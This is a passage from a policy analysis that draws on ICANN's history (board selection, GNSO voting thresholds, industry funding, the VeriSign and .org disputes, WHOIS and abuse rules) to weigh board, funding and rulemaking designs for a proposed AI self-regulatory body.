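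The case against the reform is that it abandoned user elections because of faults that could partly have been fixed. The NGO and Academic ICANN Study wanted bigger servers, more languages and clear campaign rules, with users electing as many directors as the specialist groups did. ICANN's own study committee, under the former Swedish prime minister Carl Bildt, would have let only owners of domain names represent users. *ICANN Stifling Public's Voice?* (Wagner, 2001) reported that critics attacked this as too narrow, but the proposal would at least have supplied a list of voters that somebody could check. Lynn treated the failure to agree on one kind of election as a reason to have none. Management was also not a neutral judge, because it was fighting one of the elected directors over its own records.

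On balance, Lynn's diagnosis holds up better than the remedy. A few elected directors could not have taken over the board, and one of them had just exposed an unlawful restriction that the board's own committee had approved. The founding plan gave users nine of nineteen seats. They got five in 2000 and none under the new bylaws. Since 2010 they have had one of sixteen, which ICANN's organisations for individual users fill without a public vote.

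### Today's board and the two houses

The nominating committee still fills half of the voting seats. Its members are delegates from ICANN's own groups, mostly the GNSO and the users' committee, and they deliberate in confidence. The bodies for addresses, country domains and generic domains each choose two directors. ICANN's bylaws bar government officials from voting seats, require at least one director from every region, and allow no more than five from any one region, not counting the president. These rules prevent the national majority that people feared in 2000. They do less to prevent an industry majority, because an American registry and an Asian registry may want the same thing.

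Companies have more direct power one level down, in the council that runs the GNSO and votes on policy for generic domains. The council has two houses. Registries and registrars, the companies under contract to ICANN, have three votes each in the first, and an appointee of the nominating committee has the seventh. In the second house, commercial users (businesses, trademark lawyers and internet providers) have six votes, non-commercial users have six, and another appointee has the thirteenth. A policy needs what the bylaws call a supermajority if the board is to be under strong pressure to accept it. There are three ways to get one:

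| Route | Votes needed in the contracted house (of 7) | Votes needed in the other house (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of both houses | 5 | 9 |
| Three-quarters of the contracted house, a majority of the other | 6 | 7 |
| A majority of the contracted house, three-quarters of the other | 4 | 10 |

The board can reject such a policy only if more than two-thirds of the directors vote that it is against the interests of ICANN or its community. A recommendation with less support can go forward if it wins a majority in each house, but the board can reject it by a simple majority.

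Four members of the contracted house can block any policy, even if the other sixteen members of the council support it. The registries need one registrar's vote to do this. Blocking a policy in the second house takes seven votes. Non-commercial users have six, so the contracted companies can override them if they vote almost unanimously and the commercial users and the appointee join them. Governments and the users' committee have no votes on the council.

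The veto makes it easier for registries and registrars to accept being bound by future policies, even though it looks like capture by design. An AI body that relies on contracts should expect developers to demand the same, while one backed by statute can refuse. It would be surprising if members of a contract-based body gave up their veto without getting something comparable.

### The arithmetic of an AI board

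Most plans for an AI regulator say little about its board. Demis Hassabis would like eminent scientists on it. Thomas prefers people with judgement and political skill, closer to activist investors than to academics, because specialist staff would draft the rules and the board would only approve them. Under this plan, developers would elect the industry governors, so a large company could not just claim a seat. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, and all would serve staggered terms of more than four years.

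Thomas's model is the board of FINRA, with 12 public governors and 10 from industry. If all 22 attend, a majority is 12 votes. Industry therefore needs to win over two public governors, while the public governors can pass a rule against united industry opposition only if they all vote for it. More generally, if public governors outnumber industry governors by $d$, industry needs $\lfloor d/2 \rfloor + 1$ of them for a majority. Industry needs two whether the margin is two or three, but with a margin of three, the public side can lose one vote and still have a majority. Thomas treats the two margins as equally acceptable, but an odd margin is clearly safer.

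Developers will often be divided, because they compete and a rule may burden one much more than another. Industry's share of the votes matters most for rules that all developers dislike, such as a longer wait before every release.

The larger risk is how independent governors get their seats. A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose candidates, and each would need the votes of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independents. With ten industry governors, a candidate needs six of their votes, so five can block anyone. Thomas wants to find people both sides respect, and the rule would keep out obvious partisans, but it would also keep out a critic like Auerbach. After one full cycle of terms, every independent governor would be someone most industry governors had accepted.

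A group of five could also gain by blocking every candidate. If terms last five years, two or three of the twelve independent seats fall vacant each year. Once three are empty, industry's ten governors outnumber the nine remaining independents. The independents cannot retaliate, because developers elect the industry governors directly. Thomas's design gives the supervisor a veto over candidates but includes no rule for breaking a deadlock. Long vacancies are a real risk, since ICANN's user seats stood empty for two years while appointed directors made policy.

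The simplest fix is to let governors stay until a successor takes over, but ICANN's four "boardsquatters" show that people who remain by default have weak authority and may come to like staying. A deadline would be better. If the two sides cannot agree within, say, ninety days, someone else chooses from the nominating committee's list. If the supervisor makes that choice, the president gains influence over the board, so Congress might prefer to let the independent governors decide alone.

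### Drift, and how to slow it

Seat counts can also mislead because public governors may not stay independent of industry. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) describes a worry about FINRA called "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest that pull the board away from public priorities. FINRA's definition of independence excludes people with a material business relationship with a member firm, but not a governor who hopes to work for one later, as some ICANN directors went on to work in the domain industry. Public governors have a margin of two, so industry would gain a majority if two of them drifted.

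Nguyen and colleagues doubt that a board's make-up alone can secure independence. They would use funding from neutral sources to define "safe" and "tested", and have outside institutions run the evaluations. They would also reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups. Reserved seats offer some protection against drift, because an organisation can replace a representative who changes sides. But somebody has to decide which organisations qualify, and lobbyists could target that decision instead.

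ICANN has tried all the main ways of filling a board. Private appointment was quick, but it damaged trust in the organisation, which spent years trying to recover it. Public election produced the most independent directors but was also the most obviously manipulated. The nominating committee has given ICANN a stable and geographically balanced board. However, its members come from the groups that the board oversees, so the committee is probably better at preventing a takeover by outsiders than slow drift among insiders.

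A mixed nominating committee looks like the best way to fill most of an AI body's independent seats, provided that industry has a voice in the choice but no veto. A few seats should be filled by a source that neither industry nor the committee controls. Public elections are too easy to manipulate, but a defined electorate with its own reasons to care could work, such as accredited safety researchers or the organisations that run critical infrastructure. ICANN's record supports this only moderately, because ICANN never tried a small, verified electorate alongside its nominating committee. The extra seats would not be worth the trouble if directors chosen that way voted with industry as often as the rest of the board did.

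## Who pays, and how payment shapes decisions

A board with few industry members can still depend on industry for its income. ICANN gets almost all of its money from the registries and registrars it oversees, and it has signed several contracts that were very good for them. Many critics think the money explains the contracts. But a regulator can also sign a bad contract to escape a lawsuit or because its staff misjudge the market, so each case needs to be checked separately.

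### ICANN's income

ICANN's board adopted its latest budget on 3 May 2026. BTW Media's *ICANN's budget dependence on domain names* breaks down the $165.1 million that ICANN expects to receive for ordinary operations between July 2026 and June 2027. Registries and registrars of gTLDs supply 98.1% of that money (the first three items in the table).

| Source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fees per name | $116.8 million | 70.7% |
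| Fixed fees from registries | $28.6 million | 17.3% |
| Other fees from registrars | $16.6 million | 10.1% |
| Contributions from country domains | $2.1 million | 1.3% |
| Contributions from regional IP address registries | $0.8 million | 0.5% |
| Meeting sponsorship and other income | $0.2 million | 0.1% |

Application fees for new domains and the proceeds of past auctions go into separate funds.

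Under the current rates (ICANN, 2025), the registry pays ICANN $0.2575 a year for most names and the registrar pays $0.20. A five-year .com registration therefore brings ICANN about $2.29, whatever the customer paid. A registry also pays $25,750 a year for each domain it runs. Verisign's *DNIB.com Reports Internet Has 401.6 Million Domain Name Registrations* (2026) counts 166.6 million .com names at the end of June. At these rates, those names bring ICANN about $76 million a year, or 46% of its income.

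ICANN's income rises and falls with the market because most of its fees are charged per name. After its income stopped growing, ICANN cut staff in May 2024 and froze pay for the following year. Then registrations picked up. According to ICANN's *Finance and Planning Update* (2026), it expected income of $169 million to $172 million for the year to June 2026, up from the $150 million it had budgeted. Its planners assume registrations will grow 1.7% a year while costs rise 3 to 4%, so they expect to need higher fees from January 2029.

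ICANN therefore has a financial reason to dislike any rule that puts buyers off. If it made every buyer of a gTLD name prove their identity and sales fell by 5%, it would lose roughly $5.6 million, based on its forecast of 244.4 million transactions for the year. Names that fraudsters buy for phishing bring in the same fees as names bought for honest uses. This incentive is grounds for suspicion, but it doesn't show that ICANN ever rejected a rule to protect its budget.

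Registrars also vote each year on the variable fees they pay ICANN, which come to about $53 million. Fessenden (2026), an ICANN vice president, told them in July that the current fees had passed. Their contract requires approval from registrars that together pay two-thirds of all registrar fees, so the largest registrars have the most influence. ICANN's best protection is its reserve fund, which held $222 million in April 2026. With it, ICANN could pay its bills for more than a year if some of its payers refused to cooperate.

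### Site Finder and the 2006 settlement

ICANN's hardest fight with a payer began in September 2003, when VeriSign launched Site Finder. Normally, looking up a .com name that doesn't exist returns an error. VeriSign used its control of the .com registry to send people who mistyped an address to its own page instead, which had a search engine and advertisements. Tech Monitor reported that this could have earned the company more than $20 million a year. Engineers objected because spam filters and other software relied on the error.

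ICANN ordered VeriSign to shut the service down. VeriSign obeyed and then sued in February 2004, accusing ICANN of breaking antitrust law and its contract. ICANN's summary of the case lists proceedings in federal court, in a California court and before international arbitrators.

ICANN's board approved a settlement with VeriSign on 28 February 2006 by nine votes to five, with one abstention (Carlson, 2006, *ICANN Board Approves VeriSign Deal*). VeriSign would keep .com until 2012 instead of 2007, and could raise the price by 7% in four of the six years. After 2012, its contract would renew automatically unless the company committed a serious breach and failed to fix it. ICANN got an end to the lawsuit and a 90-day procedure for reviewing new services such as Site Finder. The settlement still needed approval from the Commerce Department (ICANN, 2006), which gave it that November.

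The lawyer Wendy Seltzer (2006) argued in *ICANN Capitulates* that the deal taught everyone that "lawsuits lead to better contracts". She added that nearly all of ICANN's own constituencies had opposed it. The contract did prove lucrative for VeriSign, which used all four price rises to take a .com name from $6.00 to $7.85. There were more than 100 million .com names by the end of 2012, so the increase was worth over $185 million a year, about nine times what Site Finder might have earned.

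ICANN defended the settlement by saying that it ended a long and expensive dispute and set clear rules for new services. Site Finder also never came back. The settlement looks more like the result of a weak bargaining position than of capture, since ICANN had started by confronting VeriSign, and five directors voted against the deal. ICANN was a small non-profit facing a company that could afford to litigate for years.

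An AI regulator should expect the same pressure from developers, which are far richer than VeriSign was. The risk is greatest for a body that works through contracts, because it can settle a lawsuit by rewriting them. A body with statutory powers can't give them up in a settlement, although it can promise to use them leniently. ICANN's record is moderately good evidence for this. A private AI body that fought a leading developer in court to a final judgment without weakening its rules would be good evidence against it.

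### The price of a .com name

When the .com contract came up for renewal in 2012, ICANN's board agreed to let Verisign raise the price by 7% four more times. The Commerce Department refused and used its own agreement with Verisign, which is still in force, to freeze the price at $7.85. In October 2018, under a new administration, the department lifted the freeze and allowed rises of up to 7% in each of the last four years of every six-year period. It argued that other domains and social media had given customers more choice.

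Verisign still couldn't raise the price until ICANN changed its own contract with Verisign. The two organisations announced an amendment on 3 January 2020, together with what Verisign (2020) called a "binding Letter of Intent" on security work, under which Verisign would pay ICANN $4 million a year for five years. *Report and Analysis of Public Comments Submitted to ICANN* (Muscovitch and Cohen, 2020) counted 9,040 comments, with opponents of the price rises vastly outnumbering supporters. The analysis came from the Internet Commerce Association, whose members own large numbers of domain names and would have to pay more for them. ICANN signed the amendment in March.

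| Period | Wholesale price per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 to October 2007 | $6.00 | Original agreement |
| October 2007 to 2012 | $6.42, rising to $7.85 | 2006 settlement |
| 2012 to August 2021 | $7.85 | Commerce's freeze, then Verisign's own during the pandemic |
| September 2021 to October 2026 | $8.39, rising to $10.26 | Commerce's 2018 decision and the 2020 amendment |
| From November 2026 | $10.97 | Same terms, renewed in 2024 |
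| By 2030, if Verisign takes every rise | $13.42 | Same terms |

The 2020 amendment was worth far more to Verisign than to ICANN:

1. Four rises of 7% multiply the price by $1.07^4 \approx 1.311$, which turns $7.85 into $10.29. Rounding down to the cent each year gives the actual price of $10.26.
2. The increase is $2.41 per name per year.
3. For 166.6 million names, that comes to about $401 million a year.
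4. ICANN's $4 million a year was about 1% of this.

ICANN also receives about $43 million a year from Verisign in per-name fees for .com, but it would get the same amount if the price were still $7.85. The $401 million is approximate because Verisign gives some discounts and would probably have sold a few more names at the lower price. ICANN's budget documents show the $4 million payments ending in December 2025, while the higher price continues.

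ICANN said that it "is not a price regulator" (quoted in Domain Incite) and that it defers to the Commerce and Justice Departments on .com prices. It had also promised in 2016 to negotiate in good faith if the government changed its own agreement with Verisign. ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, wrote that staff had assessed the change thoroughly, consulted the board and taken the comments into account (ICANN, 2020).

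ICANN has no special skill in setting prices, so the appeal to competition authorities is reasonable. But its contract already limited prices, and agreeing to raise that limit was a decision about prices. ICANN collects a small fee on each name, so it loses a little money when a higher price drives customers away. At the 2020 rates of $0.25 and $0.18 per name, the $4 million payment offset the loss of 9.3 million names, or about 6% of .com, so ICANN had little financial reason to resist the increase.

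The most likely explanation is that ICANN deferred to the government, which had already approved the price rises, and showed poor judgement in taking money from Verisign while deciding how much the company could charge. The payment was less than 3% of ICANN's budget, and it doesn't prove that Verisign bought the decision. An AI body that accepts voluntary payments from a developer during a decision about that developer should expect people to distrust the decision, whatever the reasons for it. The reaction to the .com deal supports this prediction well, but it is much weaker evidence about whether such payments change decisions.

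The current contract runs until 30 November 2030. According to Verisign's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to investors, the company has a "presumptive" right of renewal, and the government needs Verisign's consent to change their separate agreement. ICANN received only 28 comments on the latest renewal (ICANN 2024). People may have concluded from what happened in 2020 that commenting was useless, or seen little point in objecting to a contract that renews almost automatically.

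Verisign's operating margin was 68% in 2025 (Domain Name Wire, *VeriSign announces price increase*, 2026). The company still complains that registrars can charge whatever they like for .com names while its own price is capped, which Murphy describes as a regular theme of its announcements (*More Verisign bitchiness as .com price rise revealed*, 2026). The complaint is weak because registrars compete to sell .com names, while nobody competes with Verisign to supply them. New customers can choose another domain, but a business that has used the same .com address for twenty years can't easily move.

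Automatic renewal is the part of ICANN's record that should worry an AI body most. A regulator has its best chance to demand new conditions when a permit expires. If a developer's certification renews unless the regulator can prove a serious breach, the regulator largely loses that chance. This conclusion rests as much on how bargaining works as on ICANN's history. The 2024 renewal is some evidence against it, because Verisign accepted new duties to deal with abusive domain names even though it could expect to keep .com anyway.

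### The price caps and the sale of .org

The .org domain is used mostly by charities, campaign groups and other non-profits. Its registry is also a non-profit, the Public Interest Registry, which the Internet Society controls. Until 2019, the registry's contract with ICANN limited price rises to 10% a year. ICANN proposed renewing the contract without that limit and received more than 3,000 public comments, almost all opposed. Its staff signed the new contract anyway on 30 June 2019.

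ICANN said it wanted older domains on the same standard contract as more than a thousand newer ones, which have no price caps. It argued that competition between domains would keep prices down, and that owners would get six months' notice of any rise and could renew for up to ten years at the old price. The notice and renewal terms did protect owners for a while. But the competition argument has the same flaw as Verisign's, because a charity that has printed its .org address on everything can't easily switch.

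In November the Internet Society announced that it would sell the registry to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. Fadi Chehadé, a former chief executive of ICANN, was advising Ethos. Many people suspected that removing the price caps had prepared the way for the sale. The Internet Society said it received the offer in September, after the renewal, and nobody has shown that ICANN's staff knew about it when they signed.

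The sale needed ICANN's consent. Xavier Becerra, California's attorney general, supervised the state's non-profits, including ICANN. His office asked ICANN for documents in January 2020, and on 15 April he wrote urging it to reject the sale. The board rejected it on 30 April, saying that the registry would have gone from serving the public to serving investors and would have taken on $360 million of debt.

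Becerra's letter probably mattered, because he had the power to investigate ICANN and sent it two weeks before the vote. But hundreds of non-profits had been campaigning against the sale for months, and the board gave its own sensible reasons for refusing. The refusal counts against the idea that ICANN always sides with whoever runs a registry. But it is a poor test of whether money sways ICANN, because ICANN would have collected the same fees from either owner. Mueller, in Georgia Tech's *How a Decades-Old Tech Battle Remains as Relevant Today as Ever*, counts the episode among the controversies that raised questions about ICANN's accountability and the influence of American jurisdiction.

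Namecheap, a large registrar, challenged ICANN's removal of the price caps from .org and .info, another old domain. In December 2022 an arbitration panel found that ICANN had broken its transparency commitments in making the decision. The panel recommended that ICANN reconsider the question but did not restore the caps. Bekele, writing for CircleID, complains that the contracts stayed exactly as they were.

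Removing the caps looks like poor judgement. ICANN's staff applied their policy of uniform contracts to a domain whose owners had good reasons to want an exception. They recorded and answered thousands of objections but changed little in response. Capture would be a more convincing explanation if ICANN had gained from the change, but its fees don't depend on the price.

Like ICANN, a private AI regulator would probably be a non-profit corporation, so the attorney general of its home state could step in if its board failed to protect the public. In 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware used similar authority to obtain conditions on OpenAI's restructuring. ICANN's record gives only modest support for relying on attorneys general, since it contains one clear example of successful intervention. Foreign governments also may not welcome oversight by an official who answers to the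 voters of one state.

### The chairman's next job

Companies can also influence a regulator by hiring the people who run it. Peter Dengate Thrush chaired ICANN's board when it voted on 20 June 2011 to let companies apply for new top-level domains. His term ended that week, and by the end of July he was executive chairman of Top Level Domain Holdings, a company that planned to apply for many of these domains.

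Dengate Thrush's move broke no ICANN rule. His vote had not decided the matter, since 13 directors voted in favour and one against, after years of preparation. But a chairman also influences the timetable, and he had pushed for a decision before he left. The episode is strong evidence that the board's rules on conflicts were inadequate, but only weak evidence that industry had captured the board.

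In December 2011 the board adopted a rule that a director who votes to approve an application for a new domain may not work for the company behind it for 12 months after the decision. The rule wouldn't have applied to Dengate Thrush, because he voted to open the programme and left before anyone could apply. The US government also applied pressure through NTIA, which added conflict-of-interest requirements to its contract for the IANA functions. In March 2012 NTIA cancelled the first round of bidding because no proposal, including ICANN's, had met all of its conditions.

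The temptation will be stronger at an AI regulator. Thomas estimates that good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year, and a developer can add shares that may be worth much more. Nguyen and colleagues want conflict-of-interest rules that make testing AI models a career instead of a step towards a job at a developer. They would also create scholarships that require recipients to work in evaluation. Thomas would let developers lend employees to the committees that draft rules. This brings in current expertise, but those employees would help draft rules for a company they will soon return to.

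A waiting period should cover people who vote on general rules as well as those who approve particular models, because a general rule can be worth more to a developer than any single approval. But if the period is too long, few good engineers will take the job. A regulator could pay people while they wait, as some banks do with departing staff. This would be expensive, but the expense would be small compared with the harm from a biased rule.

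### How to pay for an AI regulator

Most plans for an AI SRO rely on industry money, and the simplest version charges each developer a fee. With only a handful of members, each would supply a large part of the budget, so if membership were voluntary, a threat to stop paying would be serious. ICANN has thousands of payers and still depends on .com for almost half its income. An AI body funded by voluntary dues should therefore expect its largest members to get their way on costly rules. The evidence for this is moderate, because ICANN's fees are compulsory for anyone who wants to stay in business.

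Nguyen and colleagues compare developers that fund their own evaluators to companies that pay for their own credit ratings. A company that sells a bond normally pays an agency to rate it, and can choose another agency next time if it dislikes the rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed.

The comparison fits the White House accord well, because each company hires its own auditor. It also fits licensed assessors that compete for customers. It fits an SRO less well, because a developer that dislikes a ruling can't take its fees to another regulator. ICANN's registries can't switch either, so the main risks to its income are a fall in the whole market and a dispute with its largest payer.

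Thomas proposes collecting the money from companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. The levy would therefore also cover the use of foreign and open-weight models on American hardware, and no single developer would have much influence over the budget. The supervising agency would approve the budget, and Congress would set upper and lower limits on the levy as a percentage of spending on computing. The plan dilutes developers' influence less than it first appears to, because the main cloud providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have all invested in other developers, and Google trains its own leading models.

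A levy on computing could also recreate the incentive that per-name fees give ICANN. If the rate were fixed, a safety rule that slowed training and cut yearly spending on computing by 10% would also cut the regulator's budget by 10%. Congress could avoid this by having the regulator fix its budget first and then set the rate to raise that amount. For example, if the regulator needs $300 million and spending on computing is $300 billion, the rate is 0.1%. If a new rule reduces spending to $270 billion, the rate rises to about 0.11% and the regulator still receives $300 million.

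Thomas's limits allow this method, but the lower one could lead the regulator's managers to rely on the industry's growth. If the levy can never fall below a certain percentage, the regulator's income has to grow whenever the industry does. A minimum in dollars, adjusted for inflation, would protect the regulator from underfunding without giving it a stake in the market's size.

Nguyen and colleagues would keep industry money out of the writing of safety standards but have AI companies pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that runs AI benchmarks. Developers would sign multi-year agreements to provide both funding and access to their models, including unreleased ones, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

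This plan would have prevented the worst feature of the 2020 .com deal, in which a company paid ICANN while ICANN was deciding on its contract. Writing standards is also much cheaper than testing models, so governments or foundations could realistically pay for it. But neutral, reliable funding is hard to find. Congress can cut an agency's budget after an unpopular decision, and many foundations that care about AI owe their wealth to technology companies. Testers could also become dependent on developers' multi-year payments, even if the standards writers do not.

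The best arrangement seems to be public or charitable money for writing standards and a compulsory levy for everything else, with a budget fixed in advance and a reserve that covers at least a year of costs. ICANN's history supports the reserve and the compulsory fees fairly well, since they have kept it running without government money. It supports separate funding for standards only indirectly, because ICANN has never tried it. The separation would be unnecessary if bodies funded entirely by industry fees regularly adopted rules that reduced their own income.

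## How rules are written and enforced, and how long it takes

An AI regulator with a good board and secure funding could still fail by being too slow. ICANN took more than seven years to replace a temporary rule on personal data with a permanent one, and most of that time passed after its board had approved the replacement.

### From problem to contract duty

ICANN's *Annex A*, the part of the bylaws that governs consensus policies, sets out the stages:

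1. Someone asks ICANN's staff for an issue report. The board or an advisory committee can do this alone, while the GNSO's council needs a quarter of the members of each of its two houses or a majority of one. Staff have 45 days to write a first version, but can ask for more time. ICANN's general counsel also gives an opinion on whether the topic is within ICANN's remit.
2. The council decides whether to go ahead. If the board asked for the report, the council has to start the process. Otherwise it takes more than a third of each house or more than two-thirds of one, under the thresholds in ICANN (2012).
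3. A working group publishes an initial report, takes public comments and writes a final one. Commenters can't stop anything. The bylaws set no deadline, so members who dislike where the group is heading can drag out the discussion.
4. The council votes. Four of the seven members of the registries' and registrars' house can stop the policy here.
5. The board votes. If it rejects the policy, it must give written reasons, and the council can send the policy back, changed or unchanged. The board can then reject it again.
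6. Staff turn the policy into precise requirements, usually with a review team of volunteers. Nobody votes at this stage, and again there is no deadline.
7. On the effective date the policy becomes a duty under every registry's and registrar's contract.

Starting a policy process is easier than getting a policy approved. Nine of the thirteen members of the house without registries and registrars can start a process that those companies all oppose, but the companies can vote down the result a year or two later. An expedited process skips the issue report, but it needs a supermajority to start and is limited to narrow or already well-studied topics.

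### WHOIS and the law that broke the deadlock

WHOIS is the service for looking up who registered a domain name. For most of ICANN's history it showed everyone the owner's name, postal address, telephone number and email address. Police, trademark lawyers, security researchers and spammers relied on it. European data protection authorities were warning ICANN about it by 2003. In 2007 the GNSO's council rejected a compromise that would have let owners list a contact person instead of their own details. Another working group began in 2016 and had not produced a policy two years later.

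The deadlock favored people who wanted the data to stay public, because the contracts required publication until somebody changed them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took away that advantage. From 25 May 2018, it allowed fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, so a registrar with European customers might have to break either the law or its contract with ICANN.

According to the history in ICANN's *Registration Data Policy* (2026), the board adopted a temporary rule on 17 May 2018, eight days before the GDPR took effect, to bring the contracts into line with the law. The rule let companies hide most personal details. A temporary rule can last only a year, so the GNSO launched its first expedited process on 19 July. The team delivered its final report in February 2019, and the board approved most of it on 15 May, 300 days after the launch.

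The permanent policy took effect on 21 August 2025, more than six years after that vote. Until then, an interim policy continued the temporary measures. ICANN (2024) defended the long implementation by noting that the policy contained 34 recommendations and required updates to 20 other policies and procedures. ICANN called the result an example of the multistakeholder model working well, and the i2Coalition, an industry group, also counts it as a success on its *Internet Governance* page. According to Georgia Tech, Mueller's book lists the slow response to the GDPR among ICANN's problems.

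The delay harmed people with a good reason to see the hidden details more than it harmed domain owners, whose data the interim policy already protected. The 2019 recommendations included a time limit for urgent requests, such as those involving a threat to life or the exploitation of a child. ICANN added a 24-hour limit to the policy only in May 2026, and the limit has no force until ICANN can confirm that a request really comes from the police or another authority. Payne (2026), in *GNSO Council Review of ICANN86 Sevilla GAC Communiqué*, expects a team working on access to hidden data, including this problem, to report in February or March 2027. According to an earlier letter from Payne (2026), governments have objected that a new policy process for checking identities would cause undue delay.

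The timing is strong evidence that an outside law made ICANN act after years of internal discussion had failed to. The law settled the main dispute in favour of privacy without helping the two sides agree, and left those seeking access to bargain from a weaker position.

An AI body that works by consensus should expect similar deadlocks over rules such as compulsory testing before release. Developers that prefer the status quo can keep talking until a law penalizes delay. ICANN's record includes a partial exception. In 2023 registries and registrars voted for new duties to fight abuse without a legal deadline, though governments had pressed them to act.

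### The 2024 abuse rules

ICANN's contracts define DNS abuse as malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers), phishing, pharming (secretly redirecting users to fake sites) and spam that spreads any of these. Before 2024, registrars had to investigate reports of abuse but had no clear duty to stop it. The new rules require registries and registrars to act promptly once they have good evidence of abuse.

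ICANN made this change by amending the contracts, which avoided the policy process. GAC's *DNS Abuse Mitigation*, a briefing for governments, gives the dates. ICANN and the companies published a draft on 29 May 2023. Registries approved it with 80% of their votes and registrars with 94%. ICANN's board approved it in January 2024, and the duties took effect on 5 April, ten months after the draft.

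Outsiders had little influence on the text. Governments asked for changes on reporting, monitoring and the consequences of breaking the rules, but ICANN put the original draft to the vote. A private AI body could also move quickly by negotiating only with developers, but the resulting rules would probably be ones that developers can easily accept.

### How ICANN enforces them

ICANN's compliance department mostly acts on complaints, though it also audits companies. In April 2026 it received 4,376 complaints about abuse involving registrars, according to its monthly dashboard (ICANN, 2026). Staff first try to settle a case privately, and publish a breach notice only if that fails.

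Few investigations lead to a formal breach notice. The official who leads abuse enforcement said in ICANN's *Contractual Compliance Update* (2026) that by December 2025 her team had opened 463 investigations and issued four formal breach notices under the new rules. According to NiceNIC's *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement* (2026), ICANN had opened nearly 530 investigations and resolved more than 480 by April 2026, and these had contributed to action against more than 25,000 abusive names. A high rate of private settlement could mean that registrars cooperate or that ICANN is lenient, and these figures don't show which.

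Most registrars that ICANN terminates are barely in business. ICANN sent registrars eight termination notices in 2025 (ICANN) and eleven in April 2026 alone, but its *Contractual Compliance Report* (2026) attributes the April cases mainly to unpaid fees. Murphy (2026), in *“Bulletproof” registrar takes a bullet to the head* and related posts, found that four of those eleven registrars had no domains left and that their cases had been open for three or four years. ICANN had renewed the accreditation of another registrar that was at least nine months behind on its payments.

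The Estonian registrar Trustname advertised "bulletproof" registrations and promised to act on complaints only after court orders from three countries. When it confirmed that one customer was spreading malware, it gave the customer three days to move the domain elsewhere. ICANN sent its first formal notice on 10 June 2026 and ended the contract on 27 August, 78 days later. By then about 10% of Trustname's domains had been reported for phishing, up from 0.7% in January, according to CircleID's *ICANN Terminates Two Registrars as DNS Abuse and Compliance Failures Escalate*. The case was far quicker than the one against the .wed registry, but Trustname had fewer than 1,500 domains.

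Independent measurements suggest the new rules helped a little. The DNS Research Federation found that registrars and registries dealt with 20% of phishing and malware cases within 24 hours in early 2025, up from 13% in September 2024. But both figures are from after the rules took effect, so they don't compare results before and after.

There is still a great deal of abuse. Interisle's *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market* (2026) counted nearly 85 million new gTLD names in 2025, of which 8.5 million were on blocklists by mid-May 2026. It estimates that criminals may have bought twice that number. The 25,000 names in ICANN's cases equal about 0.3% of the blocklisted total, although registrars also suspend many names without prompting from ICANN.

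These counts are open to dispute. Farzaneh (2026), on the mailing list of an ICANN working group, compared blocklist entries to hearsay because they don't show what anyone did with a name. Bunton (2026), of the anti-abuse group NetBeacon, warned that it is hard to measure abuse and harder to establish who stopped it. But even if half of Interisle's blocklisted names were mistakes, ICANN's cases would cover less than 1% of the rest. Interisle also found that five registrars accounted for half of the blocklisted names, so a few well-chosen investigations could have a large effect. ICANN seems to have drawn a similar conclusion, since its *Proactive DNS Abuse Mitigation Enforcement Framework* (2026) describes plans to look for violations that complaints and audits miss.

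An AI regulator that waited for complaints would do worse than ICANN. Phishing victims can see the fake website, but nobody outside a developer can see a dangerous ability in its unreleased model. The regulator would need inspectors with regular access. Thomas proposes this, with audits that run from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. This advice is based on how visible the harm is, and ICANN's figures only illustrate it. The advice would be too pessimistic if employees and rival developers reported most serious violations.

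### One domain at a time

The 2024 rules don't require a registrar that finds one malicious name to check whether the same customer owns others, so a criminal with hundreds of names may lose them only one by one. In October 2022, a GNSO team recommended a narrow policy on malicious registrations, but the GNSO council didn't request an issue report until August 2025.

The council started the process four months later, which one speaker in ICANN's *DNS Abuse Mitigation PDP 1 Update* (2026) called "lightning speed from an ICANN standpoint". The working group first met in March 2026 and published GNSO's *DNSAM PDP 1 Initial Report* (2026) on 18 August, about six months ahead of the target in the governments' briefing. The draft would require registrars to check associated names, using information they can reasonably access. It wouldn't require them to coordinate with one another, so a criminal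 could still spread names among several registrars.

The final report is due in May 2027, with the votes and implementation to follow. The Business Constituency, ICANN's group for business users, had complained in its comments (BC 2025) that the policy process was "no longer sufficiently nimble or flexible" to deal with abuse. The early report is some evidence that a narrow topic can speed up the process, but the time saved can't make up for the three years before the process began.

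### ICANN's pace and AI's

The table compares ICANN's rules with the review that Demis Hassabis proposed for new AI models and with a recent gap between model releases.

| Rule, review or release | Start and end | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary WHOIS rule | Board vote on 17 May 2018; in force on 25 May | 8 days |
| Abuse amendments | Draft on 29 May 2023; in force on 5 April 2024 | 10 months |
| Checks on associated domains | Request in August 2025; final report due in May 2027 | 21 months, before the votes and implementation |
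| Permanent registration data policy | Launch on 19 July 2018; in force on 21 August 2025 | 7 years and 1 month |
| Accreditation of services that hide owners' details | Board vote in August 2016; unfinished in July 2026 | Almost 10 years so far |
| Proposed AI review | Submission to release | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic's models | Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026; Claude Fable 5 on 9 June | About 2 months |

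The eight-day figure makes ICANN look faster than it was, because ICANN had known for two years that the GDPR was coming. A developer that releases a model every two months would release about ten between the request for the associated-domain policy and its final report.

But the 30-day review would apply existing tests to one model, which is more like ICANN's case against Trustname than like writing the policies in the table. A regulator might well manage that in a month. Keeping the tests up to date is harder, because a rule that takes two years to write could refer to tests that every new model passes easily. An AI body with ICANN's procedures should therefore expect its rules to be out of date by the time they are finished. The evidence about ICANN's procedures is strong, since even its quickest ordinary policy took longer than new models take to appear. The prediction would be wrong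 if general rules written years earlier still caught the important risks in new models.

### A deadline with a fallback

Thomas proposes a deadline to keep an AI SRO from stalling. Left alone, the SRO's best strategy would be to write one set of rules that satisfies the law and then stop. Under the proposal, the supervisor could request a rule on a particular topic, with a time limit set by statute, and write the rule itself if the industry's version was late or inadequate.

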